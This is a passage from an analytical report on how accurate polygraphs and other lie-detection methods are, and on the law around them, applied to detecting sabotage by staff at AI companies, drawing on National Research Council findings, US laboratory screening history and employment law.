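According to the Federation of American Scientists, the psychologist David Lykken, a prominent critic of polygraph screening, argued that no set of bodily responses occurs only when people lie. The National Research Council agreed, finding that many psychological and physical processes, some of which people can consciously control, affect the measurements. A truthful person may react strongly because they fear a false accusation or sense that the examiner thinks they are guilty.

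Such errors may also be more common for some groups than for others. The National Research Council mentions 1,141 tests from US government training classes, in which truthful African American examinees failed significantly more often than truthful white examinees. However, no research report on those tests is available, and a separate analysis of 375 tests found no reliable difference.

Lykken's objection rules out an infallible lie detector, but it doesn't show that the polygraph is useless. Doctors find it useful to take a patient's temperature even though many diseases cause fever. Lykken himself supported concealed information tests in investigations of specific incidents. Experiments can measure how often the responses mislead examiners.

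### What the National Research Council found

The National Research Council based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies. Fifty were laboratory studies, in which researchers typically had some participants commit a mock crime and lie about it. The participants were mostly students, military trainees and other volunteers. The other seven studies used police or examiners' records of real cases in which a confession or other strong evidence later indicated who was guilty.

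The laboratory studies covered 3,099 tests and had a median AUROC of 0.86. The field studies covered 582 tests and had a median of 0.89, but the difference from the laboratory studies could easily be due to chance. Among the laboratory studies, the median was 0.88 for concealed information tests and 0.85 for comparison question tests, but this difference was not statistically significant either. The committee concluded that specific-incident tests can distinguish lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection".

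Results varied widely around these medians. At thresholds that flagged about 10% of truthful people, the share of liars caught ranged from 43% to 100% across studies. The National Research Council could not explain much of this variation by the type of test, the quality of the study or who had paid for it. Newer studies did not report higher accuracy than older ones.

Examiners reading the same charts can also disagree widely. In a 1981 study by Szucko and Kleinmuntz, six experienced interpreters rated how likely each of 30 people was to be guilty of a mock crime. If all six had used the same cutoff for failing people, the most lenient would have failed 27% of the innocent people and the strictest 76%. An employee's result could depend heavily on who read the chart.

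The committee thought the published figures almost certainly overstated accuracy in ordinary use. Laboratories test people under uniform conditions, often within minutes of the mock crime, and participants lose little if they fail. Higher stakes could make innocent people more afraid, although supporters argue that they also make liars easier to catch. In real cases, examiners often know the evidence before they begin, which may influence how they read the chart. Medical tests, too, usually perform worse in general use than in the studies that introduced them.

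### AUROC and the percentage of correct verdicts

An AUROC of 0.86 corresponds to about 78% correct verdicts, not 86%, at a threshold where the test is equally accurate for liars and truthful people. This estimate uses the same method as the National Research Council, which calculates about 82% for an AUROC of 0.90 and about 73% for 0.80.

Examiners can also raise their reported accuracy by declaring difficult cases inconclusive and leaving them out. In nine datasets from the US Defense Department's polygraph institute, the share of inconclusive results ranged from none to half. If an examiner gives no verdict on half of the people tested and correctly judges 90% of the rest, they have correctly classified only 45% of everyone tested.

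The committee used a hypothetical test with an AUROC of 0.90 to show how much the results depend on who takes it. It compared results for 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, with results for 10,000 employees of national laboratories, including ten spies. Each row of the table uses a threshold that catches the stated share of guilty people.

| Group | Share of guilty caught | Guilty who fail | Innocent who fail | Guilty who pass | Innocent who pass | Correct verdicts |
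|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects | 80% | 4,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 4,200 | 82% |
| Suspects | 50% | 2,500 | 170 | 2,500 | 4,830 | 73% |
| Suspects | 20% | 1,000 | 19 | 4,000 | 4,981 | 60% |
| Employees | 80% | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 | 84% |
| Employees | 50% | 5 | 340 | 5 | 9,650 | 97% |
| Employees | 20% | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 | 99.5% |

At the 80% threshold, 83% of the suspects who fail are guilty, but only 0.5% of the employees who fail are spies. The test catches 8 of the 10 spies and flags about 1,600 innocent employees, or 200 for each spy. (The figure of 208 given earlier for the same test is slightly higher because the table rounds the false-positive rate down to 16%.)

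At the 20% setting, the test classifies 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. About 20 innocent people still fail for each spy caught.

These figures are optimistic, because the committee did not expect real polygraph screening to reach an AUROC of 0.90. It also pointed out that doctors can often follow a crude screening test with a more accurate one, but that no comparable follow-up test exists for the polygraph.

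Investigations inside an AI company would probably fall between the two groups in the table. A test with the laboratory median of 0.86, set to catch 80% of culprits, would flag about 25% of innocent people. In the earlier example of ten suspects, one of them guilty, that means about 2.8 false alarms per detection. An employee who failed would still probably be innocent, but the result could help investigators decide whose work to examine first.

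### The Test for Espionage and Sabotage

The US Department of Energy's screening programme uses a version of the comparison question test called the Test for Espionage and Sabotage. Examiners ask employees whether they have committed espionage or sabotage, given classified information to someone without authorisation, or had unauthorised contact with a foreign national.

The Defense Department's polygraph institute tried the test on volunteers, some of whom had carried out a staged offence. Only one of its three early studies met the National Research Council's quality standards. In that study, the test had an AUROC of 0.90 and flagged about 85% of the deceptive volunteers and about 22% of the truthful ones. If these rates held in a workforce with one saboteur per 1,000 people, the test would produce about 260 false alarms for each saboteur it caught.

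The real false-positive rate was probably higher, because all three studies gave examiners a way to discard their mistakes. The researchers had told deceptive volunteers to confess as soon as an examiner accused them, so if someone failed and did not confess, the examiner knew that the result was probably wrong. The examiner could then look for an innocent explanation, and some volunteers who supplied one were removed from the study. Nobody searched the correct results for reasons to discard them. If 30 of 100 truthful volunteers fail and the researchers exclude 10 of those 30, the reported false-positive rate is 22% (20 of 90) instead of 30%.

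The staged offences also made the test easier than real screening. Each guilty volunteer had one recent act to lie about and knew that it counted, whereas a real employee may be unsure what counts. An honest engineer who is asked whether they have ever made an unauthorised change might think of the night they repaired a failing service without approval. Two engineers who had done the same thing could react very differently because only one considered it relevant.

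Examiners in several screening studies could not reliably tell which question a person had lied about, even when they could tell that the person was lying. Examiners usually press people about the question that seemed to cause trouble, so a saboteur might face further questions about foreign contacts, admit to an unreported dinner with a visiting researcher, and satisfy the examiner without discussing the sabotage.

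The other screening experiments were less encouraging. In one by Barland, Honts and Barger, examiners missed 66% of the guilty participants. The only study of real screening, which fell short of the committee's quality standards, covered 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. The polygraph's AUROC was 0.81. The applicants answered questions about convictions, bankruptcy and recent marijuana use, which researchers can check far more easily than secret sabotage. If 1 in 1,000 people tested were a saboteur, a test with that AUROC that caught 80% of saboteurs would falsely flag about 430 people for each saboteur it caught.

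### The dispute since 2003

Supporters of the polygraph say that later research has confirmed its accuracy. In 2011 the American Polygraph Association, a professional body for examiners, surveyed the evidence and put accuracy at 85% to 89%, according to *Does the polygraph work*, a page on a British polygraph website. The lower figure was for tests covering several separate issues, with a 95% interval of 77% to 93%. The website argues that people often confuse these tests with tests about a specific incident, and quote accuracy figures from investigations or criticisms of screening as if they applied to both.

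Honts and colleagues made the most extensive case for comparison question tests. They combined 138 datasets containing 11,053 verdicts, and 43% of the datasets had appeared since the National Research Council stopped collecting evidence. They measured accuracy as the correlation between a person's guilt and the examiner's verdict, counting inconclusive results as halfway between truthful and deceptive. The average correlation was 0.69, which they converted to an AUROC of 0.91. They left out broad pre-employment screening tests.

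The paper also covers 11 studies with typical results. Excluding inconclusive tests, examiners were right about 91.6% of guilty people and 78.9% of innocent ones, or 86% overall. But 18.3% of the tests on innocent people were inconclusive, so only about 64% of innocent people were cleared. Innocent people fare worse if agencies treat inconclusive results as failures. The paper cites Honts's analysis of US government data, which estimated that only 17% of innocent people would avoid interrogation under the FBI's rules.

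Two years earlier, Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Current status of forensic lie detection*. They found that the quality of research had changed little since 2003 and that the National Research Council's conclusions still stood. They also accused supporters of comparison question tests of misrepresenting the Council's report as evidence that the tests were highly accurate.

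The two sides disagree mainly about how researchers can know who was lying. In an experiment, researchers know because they assigned the roles, but the participants have little to fear. In a real case, the fear is genuine, but researchers usually rely on a confession to establish guilt, and the polygraph may have led to that confession.

Checking polygraph results against confessions can make even a coin toss look accurate. In a hypothetical set of 100 crimes, each has one guilty and one innocent suspect. For each crime, an examiner tosses a coin to decide which suspect failed the polygraph, then interrogates that person. The coin picks the guilty suspect 50 times, and 20 of those suspects confess. Each confession confirms that the coin was right about both suspects. In the other 50 cases, the examiner interrogates the innocent suspect, who does not confess, so the case remains unsolved.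 A study that included only cases with a confession would therefore find the coin 100% accurate.

Real investigations are less extreme. Some culprits confess because of other evidence, and some innocent people confess falsely. Honts and colleagues regard the critics' version of this argument as speculation. They point out that the test also works in experiments, where researchers know the truth, and cite two field studies that established guilt without confessions, by testing pairs of people whose results could be checked against each other. The correlations were 0.72 and 0.80, no lower than the average of 0.71 for all the field studies. The critics dispute this method too, and two studies are too few to resolve the disagreement.

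The correlation was higher in field studies (0.76) than in experiments (0.64). Honts and colleagues argue that experiments underestimate accuracy because people react more clearly when they have more to lose. But selecting cases by confession would also raise the field results. In the experiments, where confessions could not cause this bias, the correlation was 0.66 when participants were offered a reward and 0.61 when they were not, which was not a significant difference. Motivation may still matter when people's jobs or freedom are at stake, but the evidence does not separate its effect from that of selecting cases by confession.

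Confessions are also weak evidence that a polygraph works, because people may confess to a machine that doesn't. The National Research Council describes an experiment with students who had secretly received help on a test. Of the 20 connected to a fake lie detector, 13 admitted it, compared with 1 of the 20 questioned without one. A company might get a confession from a saboteur in the same way, but the confession wouldn't show whether the polygraph's charts were accurate.

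Researchers on both sides of the polygraph debate have an interest in its outcome. Handler worked for Converus, a lie-detection company, when the 2021 analysis appeared. The paper acknowledges that many field researchers conduct polygraph tests for a living or appear in court as expert witnesses for or against them. It also calls the lack of variety in field methods a clear weakness.

This dispute matters to a company choosing between three suspects, one of them guilty. Using the typical results from Honts and colleagues, a suspect who failed the test would have about a 71% chance of being guilty, up from 33% beforehand. If the true AUROC were only 0.70 and the threshold caught 80% of culprits, that chance would be about 43%, which barely justifies treating the suspect differently from the other two.

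The dispute matters much less for screening. If one employee in 1,000 were a saboteur, even the supporters' typical results would give about 210 false alarms per detection, almost the same as the National Research Council's figure. The 210 figure rests on the generous assumption that screening is as accurate as investigating a specific incident.

### Countermeasures

Countermeasures are deliberate attempts to distort a polygraph test. The National Research Council described a series of laboratory studies in which short training in countermeasures substantially reduced the chance that an examiner would catch a deceptive participant. Other studies found weak or inconsistent effects. Most of the evidence for strong effects came from Honts, one of the polygraph's leading defenders, and his collaborators. The council's committee wanted independent laboratories to confirm these results.

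Examiners say they can spot countermeasures, but in most of the later experiments, the people acting as examiners were poor at detecting them. Research assistants often took that role, and a real examiner with years of experience might do better. However, the committee found no published research on examinees with both extensive training in countermeasures and a strong motive to beat the test. A foreign intelligence service could provide both, so countermeasures are a greater concern with recruited employees than with an engineer who acts in anger.

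Innocent people also use countermeasures because they fear a false result, so evidence of countermeasures doesn't prove guilt. But some countermeasures make truthful people look deceptive, and some agencies treat any attempt to use them as a failed test.

Even moderately effective countermeasures would make screening much less useful. If they cut the share of spies caught in the National Research Council's example from 80% to 40%, the test would catch four spies instead of eight and still flag about 1,600 innocent employees. The number of innocent employees flagged for each spy caught would double to about 400. Honts and colleagues accept that comparison question tests are vulnerable to countermeasures in experiments, but say that the evidence from real cases is anecdotal.

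### Newer lie detectors

Engineers have tried to improve on the polygraph by measuring brain activity, the voice and facial expressions, and by using computers to score the charts. In 2003, the National Research Council found that none of the alternatives had outperformed the polygraph. It thought brain measurements had good potential in theory, but research was at an early stage, and nobody could tell whether they would ever detect lies in real time. Computer scoring could use more of the chart than an examiner does, but existing programs had not been tested enough to show that they were more accurate than traditional scoring.

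Those verdicts are more than twenty years old, and sensors and machine learning have improved greatly since. But better measurement does not solve the problem that Lykken identified. An eye tracker can measure a pupil very precisely, but the pupil may widen whether someone is lying, worried or thinking hard. A machine-learning classifier can find patterns that no examiner would notice, but what it learns depends on its training examples. If those examples come from cases that ended in confessions, the classifier may learn to reproduce the examiners' mistakes. If they come from experiments, it may learn how volunteers behave when told to lie.

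Suppose one employee in 1,000 is a saboteur, and a company wants such a tool to catch 80% of saboteurs with no more than one false alarm per detection. The tool could then flag only about 0.08% of honest employees, which requires an AUROC of about 0.998 under the bell-curve model used earlier for research audits. Accepting ten false alarms per detection would lower the required AUROC only to about 0.99.

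Proving that a tool was this accurate would require a very large trial. Researchers would have to test about 3,750 honest people, even if the tool flagged none of them, to be 95% confident that its false-positive rate was no higher than 0.08%. The typical laboratory study in the National Research Council's review tested 48 people, including the liars.

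## Polygraph screening at US weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies

The US Department of Energy has three nuclear weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Like AI companies, they depend on scientists who are hard to replace and who could do great harm if they turned against their employer. In 1999 the Department began giving polygraph tests to staff who were under no suspicion. It largely stopped in 2006, after years of objections from its scientists and a critical review that it had funded.

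### How the laboratories came to screen their scientists

Until 1999 the Department of Energy used the polygraph only to investigate particular events. According to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, a 2009 Congressional Research Service report, the change followed intelligence suggesting that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, who worked at Los Alamos. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. They brought 59 other counts, and he pleaded guilty to one, unlawfully keeping national security information. In February 1998 President Clinton ordered the Department to strengthen its counterintelligence and to consider polygraph screening.

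The first tests included questions about espionage, sabotage in general, and deliberate damage to a government information system. The last topic is close to what an AI company would want to ask about. The number of people covered by the testing rose quickly and then fell.

| Date | Decision | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | The Department starts screening | About 800 |
| August 1999 | The Department proposes adding contractors with access to its most sensitive information | 3,000 |
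| Autumn 1999 | Congress makes screening compulsory and widens it | 13,000 |
| April 2003 | The Department proposes keeping the programme, which Congress had widened again in 2000 | More than 20,000 |
| September 2003 | The deputy secretary suggests a smaller programme | About 4,500 |
| October 2006 | A new rule ends screening without specific cause | 2,000 to 2,500 in 2006–2007 |

Congress drove most of the growth in polygraph screening. The Department of Energy had planned to test 3,000 people but dropped the plan after some laboratory employees protested. In December 1999 the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, said that testing 800 would be enough.

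### Why scientists objected and the Department gave way

The scientists objected mainly that the polygraph had too little scientific support. A panel that reviewed the laboratories for the House intelligence committee in 2000 found that many staff had a "very negative" attitude to the polygraph. The panel attributed this partly to scientists' preference for precise and reliable techniques, and noted that many of the sceptics had never taken a test. It considered the polygraph essential to counterintelligence.

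In November 2000 the Department of Energy commissioned the National Academy of Sciences to review polygraph research, particularly on screening. The Academy's National Research Council published its findings in October 2002. It concluded that screening forced the Department to choose between wrongly suspecting too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats. A separate commission on security at the laboratories reported "severe morale problems" and wanted to screen only people with access to the most sensitive secrets.

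The Department still proposed to keep the programme, citing terrorism and the war in Iraq. Most of the public comments were critical, and managers at the weapons laboratories worried about morale and recruitment. Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the committee overseeing the Department, called the system an affront. In 2005 the Department proposed a smaller compulsory programme, arguing that the National Research Council had rejected polygraph results only as the sole basis for decisions about access. Ten people or groups commented on this proposal, and only one supported its reliance on the polygraph.

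The final rule, the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), replaced general polygraph screening with a review of each person's security file and other records. An employee takes a polygraph only if:

- the review raises unresolved questions about foreign connections;
- a job involving another agency's work requires a test;
- another agency asks for a test before the employee transfers to it;
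- the employee comes up in a random selection; or
- investigators are looking into a specific incident.

The Department of Energy said this brought it into line with the National Research Council's report and with the practice of the intelligence agencies. The comparison with the agencies is odd, since they screen their own staff. The Department refused to abolish the tests altogether because Congress had ordered it to set up a new polygraph programme. It also kept its policy that nobody should lose a job or access because of a polygraph result alone. A copy of the Department's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Program* (2006) shows that the rule was still in the federal regulations in July 2026.

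Testing people whose files raise a question about foreign connections should produce fewer false alarms per detection, because a larger share of them is presumably guilty. Random selection is still screening and doesn't have this advantage, but the Department kept it for its deterrent effect.

### Does screening deter spies?

Expecting a polygraph may keep an employee from spying or a spy from applying for the job. Agencies can't count the people who thought about spying and decided against it, but the National Research Council thought that screening probably did deter some people, and that random tests probably deterred more than tests at fixed intervals. It found strikingly little scientific evidence about what makes deterrence work.

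Deterrence also depends on what people believe about the test, and it would be much weaker if employees learned that almost nobody fails. Several commenters on the Department's proposal argued that a test known to miss guilty people would deter few of them. The polygraph might deter an engineer acting alone out of anger, but it may not deter a spy trained to beat it at all.

Screening can put off honest people too. The National Research Council warned that good candidates might avoid security agencies for fear of a false result, and that losing a nuclear physicist does more harm than losing a baggage screener. The risk may be greater for AI companies than it was for the laboratories, because an AI researcher who objects to a polygraph can usually join a competitor, while a weapons designer has few other employers to choose from.

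### Admissions during the interview

Agencies also value what people say during the test, whatever the charts show. In 1983 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that security officials at the National Security Agency were more interested in people's admissions than in their test results. In the Hindustan Times' *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026), a former CIA officer describes how an examiner suggests that the chart shows something unusual, and the applicant then volunteers a minor security lapse, an undeclared relationship or drug use from decades earlier.

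A background check might never have found these things, and an undeclared foreign relationship could matter a great deal. But most of the officer's examples would not disqualify anyone alone. A saboteur has far more reason to stay silent than someone who once smoked marijuana, so the number of admissions is weak evidence of how many saboteurs the interview would expose. The experiment with a fake lie detector also showed that an admission is not evidence that the machine works.

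An agency that values admissions may start to collect them for their own sake. *Polygraphs and Leaks* (Aftergood, 2012) describes a McClatchy Newspapers investigation of the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates US spy satellites. The investigation found that officials rewarded examiners who pressed people about their private lives, sometimes with cash bonuses, and rebuked examiners who refused.

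### Lenient thresholds and false confidence

An agency can avoid accusing hundreds of innocent people by setting the threshold so that few people fail. The National Research Council said that several agencies, including the Department of Energy, appeared to be doing this. In one set of 8,784 Defense Department tests, only 290 people (3.3%) reacted significantly or provided substantive information. After the FBI discovered that its agent Robert Hanssen was a Russian spy, it tested about 700 staff, and its director said that results remained unresolved for fewer than 1%.

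The bell-curve model used earlier for research audits gives a rough idea of how many spies a polygraph would catch. A test with an AUROC of 0.80 catches about 26% of spies if it flags 3.3% of innocent people, and about 13% if it flags 1%. Three tests at the 1% setting over a career would have about a one in three chance of catching a spy, if the results were independent. Hanssen spied for 15 years, and the National Research Council judged that three tests in that time would probably not have exposed him before he had done considerable damage.

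The opposite policy also causes problems. At one point the CIA had several hundred employees with unresolved polygraph results, and some were in effect suspended for years. A commission led by William Webster, a former FBI director, said this had "a devastating effect on morale" and recommended testing only the people who could do the most harm. The National Research Council agreed, but pointed out that testing fewer people reduces the total number of false alarms without making each honest person who takes the test any less likely to fail it.

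Lenient thresholds may still be worthwhile if the aim is to deter people or obtain admissions, but managers may treat a pass as proof of loyalty. The National Research Council found a widespread belief among polygraph and counterintelligence officials that anyone who passed was "cleared". If one employee in 1,000 is a spy, someone who passes the lenient test described above still has about a 1 in 1,300 chance of being one. A manager who relaxed other precautions after a pass would make the organisation less safe. Stephen Fienberg, who chaired the review, warned in CBS News' *Not Close Enough For Government Work* that overconfidence could lead agencies to neglect periodic security reviews.

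Frank Horvath, a criminologist at Michigan State University, replied in the same report that critics had no better way to catch a spy. No other lie detector had proved more accurate, but the National Research Council preferred measures that don't involve judging people's honesty, such as making espionage harder to carry out and easier to detect.

### Spies who passed and a spy who failed

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia, passed two polygraph tests while doing so, as The Daily Beast's *Trump DOJ's Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* recounts. In a 2000 letter from prison, quoted by Aftergood, Ames wrote that America's heavy reliance on the polygraph "has gotten us into a lot of trouble."

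Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba from the mid-1980s until the FBI arrested her in 2001. She passed a polygraph in 1994, reportedly after Cuban intelligence trained her to beat it. Published experiments on countermeasures have not tested anyone like her, so her case matters more than a single case normally would.

The polygraph also helped to expose Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Russia. He took routine tests in late 1995, and the results suggested deception about contact with a foreign intelligence service. Investigators then looked into his travel and finances, and the FBI arrested him in November 1996. The CIA used the results as a reason to investigate further, which is the only use of screening results that the National Research Council accepted.

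These cases show that screening can miss spies and sometimes catch one, but they don't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many undiscovered spies have passed. They also don't show how many innocent colleagues failed for each spy who, like Nicholson, was caught. All three were professional intelligence staff spying for foreign governments, and an AI engineer with a grievance might react to a polygraph quite differently.

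### Leak investigations in 2025 and 2026

US agencies still use the polygraph routinely. Officials with access to top-secret files may take one every few years to keep their clearance, according to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026). Since early 2025, the Trump administration has also used it widely to look for people who talk to the press. The FBI confirmed in April 2025 that it was testing employees for this purpose, according to NPR's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025). The Department of Homeland Security also tested employees, and the acting head of the federal disaster agency reportedly had to take a test.

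In the summer of 2026, investigators polygraphed about 50 members of the military's Joint Staff after reports that the war with Iran had depleted US weapons stocks. Swan, Entous and Haberman report in *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests* that investigators asked people whether they had given classified information to journalists and whether they had disclosed the shortages. CBS News reported that several dozen officials took tests, including some from US Central Command, and that nobody failed the questions about leaks.

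That result is better evidence of the threshold used than of the officials' innocence. A test set to catch 80% of the guilty would probably have failed about a dozen of 50 innocent people. The examiners must have used a much more lenient threshold, or talked people through their reactions until the examiners were satisfied. Either the leaker was not in the group or the test missed the leaker.

Leaders can also use the polygraph to test whether employees are loyal to them. SlashGear's *How Polygraph Tests Work* relays a *New York Times* report that the FBI asked some employees whether they had said anything negative about its director, Kash Patel. An AI company's executives could use a test about sabotage to find out who had spoken to a regulator or a journalist.

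The most senior people may also escape testing, whereas an engineer who threatened to resign rather than take a polygraph would probably lose their job. When President Reagan ordered polygraphs in leak investigations in 1983, his secretary of state, George Shultz, made that threat and was excused.

Officials sometimes use only the threat of a test. In November 2026, The Daily Beast, citing Bloomberg, reported that a senior Justice Department official had given political appointees 48 hours to confess to leaking or possibly face a polygraph.

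The Pentagon is spending $31 million to modernise the polygraph. Defense News' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026) found that the budget included AI scoring of results and thermal cameras to detect changes in blood flow. Government slides also described AI systems that would look for deception in people's speech. After Defense News asked about scientists' and lawyers' criticisms, the agency responsible said its current research did not involve large language models, facial expressions or voice analysis. It did not say whether it had dropped other kinds of AI for detecting deceptive language. An official had said in July the models learned mainly from laboratory studies of volunteers.

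### What an AI company may lawfully do

Most private companies in the United States can't copy these screening programmes, because the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars them from requiring or requesting a lie-detector test. The ban applies to tests of both job applicants and employees, and it covers voice-stress analysers and similar devices as well as the polygraph. Newer tools marketed for judging honesty from someone's eyes or face would probably count as similar devices.

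The Act doesn't apply to government employers. The Department of Energy explains that it also lets the federal government test certain contractors' staff, including those who work for intelligence agencies, do defence-related nuclear work or have access to top-secret information. Some employees of an AI company with a classified contract might therefore take polygraphs, but the government would give the tests, and the exemption would not allow the company to screen its other engineers.

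The Act gives employers more freedom when they are investigating a specific economic loss or injury to their business, and it lists industrial sabotage as an example. An employer may then request a polygraph if the employee had access to the property concerned and the employer reasonably suspects that the employee was involved. Before the test, the employer must explain the incident and the grounds for suspicion in writing.

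Under federal regulations, access alone is not enough for reasonable suspicion. If ten engineers could have altered a damaged file, the company couldn't test all ten just because they had access, although the earlier example of ten suspects assumed it could. It would need further evidence, such as a log showing that one of them had opened the file at an unusual time. The written explanation could also reveal the details that a concealed information test depends on.

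The employee may refuse the test or stop it at any point. The employer can't dismiss or discipline someone for refusing or failing without other evidence, which can include the evidence that justified the suspicion. In practice, a company needs a fairly good case against someone before it can use the polygraph.

States can add stricter rules. California, where most leading US AI companies have their headquarters, forbids private employers from making a polygraph a condition of employment. An employer there that requests a test must tell the person in writing that they have the right to refuse.

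In Ontario, Canada, employees have a legal right not to take a lie-detector test, and employers may not ask them to, even when investigating a loss. The police may still request a test in their own investigations. A company with offices in both Ontario and the United States would need different procedures for the same incident.

### Proposals to polygraph AI staff

There appears to be no public report of an AI company giving its staff polygraph tests. The only specific proposal found for polygraph-testing AI researchers is in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which considers how governments could enforce international limits on AI development. It suggests sponsoring lie-detection research and using the technology as extra screening when officials talk to high-risk researchers, or to public officials likely to know about secret projects. The tests would be used to detect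 forbidden research, not sabotage within a company.

AI companies are using methods other than polygraphs against insiders. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring. In a filing before its stock market listing, it said that people had sought jobs there under false identities. Using a polygraph to detect them would be unlawful, and it would be unnecessary because the company can check applicants' identities directly.

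OpenAI also trains its employees to recognise approaches by foreign spies, according to NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley* (2026). NDTV quotes Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as 90% certain that spies have already infiltrated the leading AI companies. Even if he is right, a few spies among thousands of employees would be too low a base rate for polygraph screening to work well.

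The government could still polygraph more AI staff. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends that companies match the vetting to the harm each person could do. Most staff would need only basic checks, while the few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would need detailed questionnaires and continuous vetting. The article does not propose polygraphs, but if the government gave some of those few people top-secret access as part of its work with AI companies, the Act would allow it to polygraph them.

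## Interviews, written integrity tests and staged tests of employees

Most AI companies can't lawfully screen their staff with a polygraph, but they can interview them, give them a written integrity test, or stage an opportunity for misconduct and watch what they do. Untrained interviewers judge honesty barely better than chance. Written tests have some value in predicting ordinary misconduct across large groups of employees. Staged tests show how a person behaves, but they suit bribery and theft better than sabotage.

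### Detecting lies in an interview

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) is a meta-analysis combining earlier studies in which a total of 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special aids or training. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to believe what they heard, recognising 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

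Under the bell-curve model used earlier for research audits, those rates imply an AUROC of about 0.56. Suppose a manager this accurate questions ten engineers, one of whom planted a flaw. On average, the manager would raise about 7.5 false alarms per detection, so an engineer who seemed to be lying would have about a 12% chance of being guilty, up from 10% before the interview.

Experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. Police officers and other professionals are correct about 56% of the time, against 54% for everyone else, and the difference could be due to chance. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that Bond and DePaulo later looked for individuals with a special talent. The best scored about 75%, no higher than the luckiest person in a group that large would probably score by guessing.

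Lies are hard to detect partly because their outward signs are faint at best. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent, which could count against an honest engineer who explains things badly. Levine (2018) points out that people worldwide expect liars to look nervous and avoid eye contact. This expectation makes courses in reading body language easy to sell, regardless of whether they work.

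### Training and the strategic use of evidence

Interviewers can improve their chances of detecting lies by making lying harder. Keeping a false story consistent takes more mental effort than telling the truth, so an interviewer might ask unexpected questions or press for more detail. ZME Science's *How to spot a liar* describes a meta-analysis of 23 studies of this approach, with nearly 3,000 participants. Observers who knew which signs to look for were right nearly 75% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't.

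In another technique, the strategic use of evidence, the interviewer holds back what the company knows until the person has given their own version of events. Suppose a log shows that an engineer's account edited a training-data filter at 11 p.m. The interviewer first asks what the engineer did that evening, then asks whether they used any of the data tools, and only then mentions the log, vaguely at first and then in more detail. An innocent engineer has no reason to hide the edit and may well mention it early, while a guilty one may deny it and then have to keep changing the story.

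Police trainees who had learned this technique detected deception with 85.4% accuracy, according to *Scientific Interrogation* (2025). If that figure held for both liars and truthful people, questioning the same ten engineers would produce about 1.5 false alarms per detection. Granhag and Hartwig, who co-wrote the article, have long promoted the technique, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

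It is also unclear how much practice interviewers need. In *Strategic Use of Evidence Training*, some participants practised on suspects played by an AI model before questioning human volunteers. These participants judged the volunteers more accurately than a control group did, but their advantage over people who received only instructions was not robust.

The technique requires evidence about a particular event, so it's no use for screening. Even in an investigation, an engineer who knows which actions the company logs can prepare a story that fits the logs. A saboteur can also admit writing the flawed line but call it a mistake, so the interviewer would need evidence of planning, such as Davis Lu's internet searches.

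### Overt and personality-based tests

Written integrity tests come in two forms. An overt test asks directly about honesty. It might ask applicants whether they agree that "most people would keep a spare laptop if the company sent them one by mistake", on the theory that dishonest people think dishonesty is normal. A personality-based test measures traits such as self-control and reliability without making its purpose obvious. It might ask applicants whether "I often start a new project before I finish the last one" describes them (both example items are invented).

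Researchers judge these tests by how closely people's scores correlate with their later behaviour at work. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't help predict behaviour, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

*Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) combined 665 correlations based on 576,460 data points. It estimated a correlation of 0.41 between integrity test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance. The tests also predicted theft, disciplinary problems and absence, and were better at predicting disruptive behaviour in general than theft alone. A technical report on the research, *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, cautions that studies which test people and measure their misconduct at the same time may overestimate how well a test would work in hiring.

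Critics worried that much of the evidence was unpublished and came from companies that sell the tests. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) therefore used stricter rules for including studies. Its 104 studies came in similar numbers from test publishers and other researchers, and gave much lower correlations with job performance.

| Outcome and source of data | Correlation with test score |
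|---|---|
| Job performance, Ones and colleagues | 0.41 |
| Job performance, Van Iddekinge and colleagues | 0.15 |
| Job performance, publishers' studies only | 0.27 |
| Job performance, other researchers' studies only | 0.12 |
| Misconduct that employees reported themselves | 0.42 |
| Misconduct in employee records | 0.15 |
| Misconduct that other people reported | 0.11 |

The last five rows come from Van Iddekinge and colleagues. The gap between the publishers' results and everyone else's gives employers a reason to ask who carried out a study. It doesn't prove bias, since publishers may have better data.

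Integrity test scores have a correlation of 0.42 with self-reported misconduct and 0.15 with recorded misconduct. The 0.42 may partly reflect how candid people are, since someone who admits to theft on the test will probably also admit it in a survey, and someone who lies on the test will probably lie in the survey too. The 0.15 may be too low, because records leave out misconduct that nobody discovered. For detecting sabotage, however, the self-report figure is a poor guide, because a saboteur has every reason to lie on both the test and the survey.

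### The dispute over the correlations

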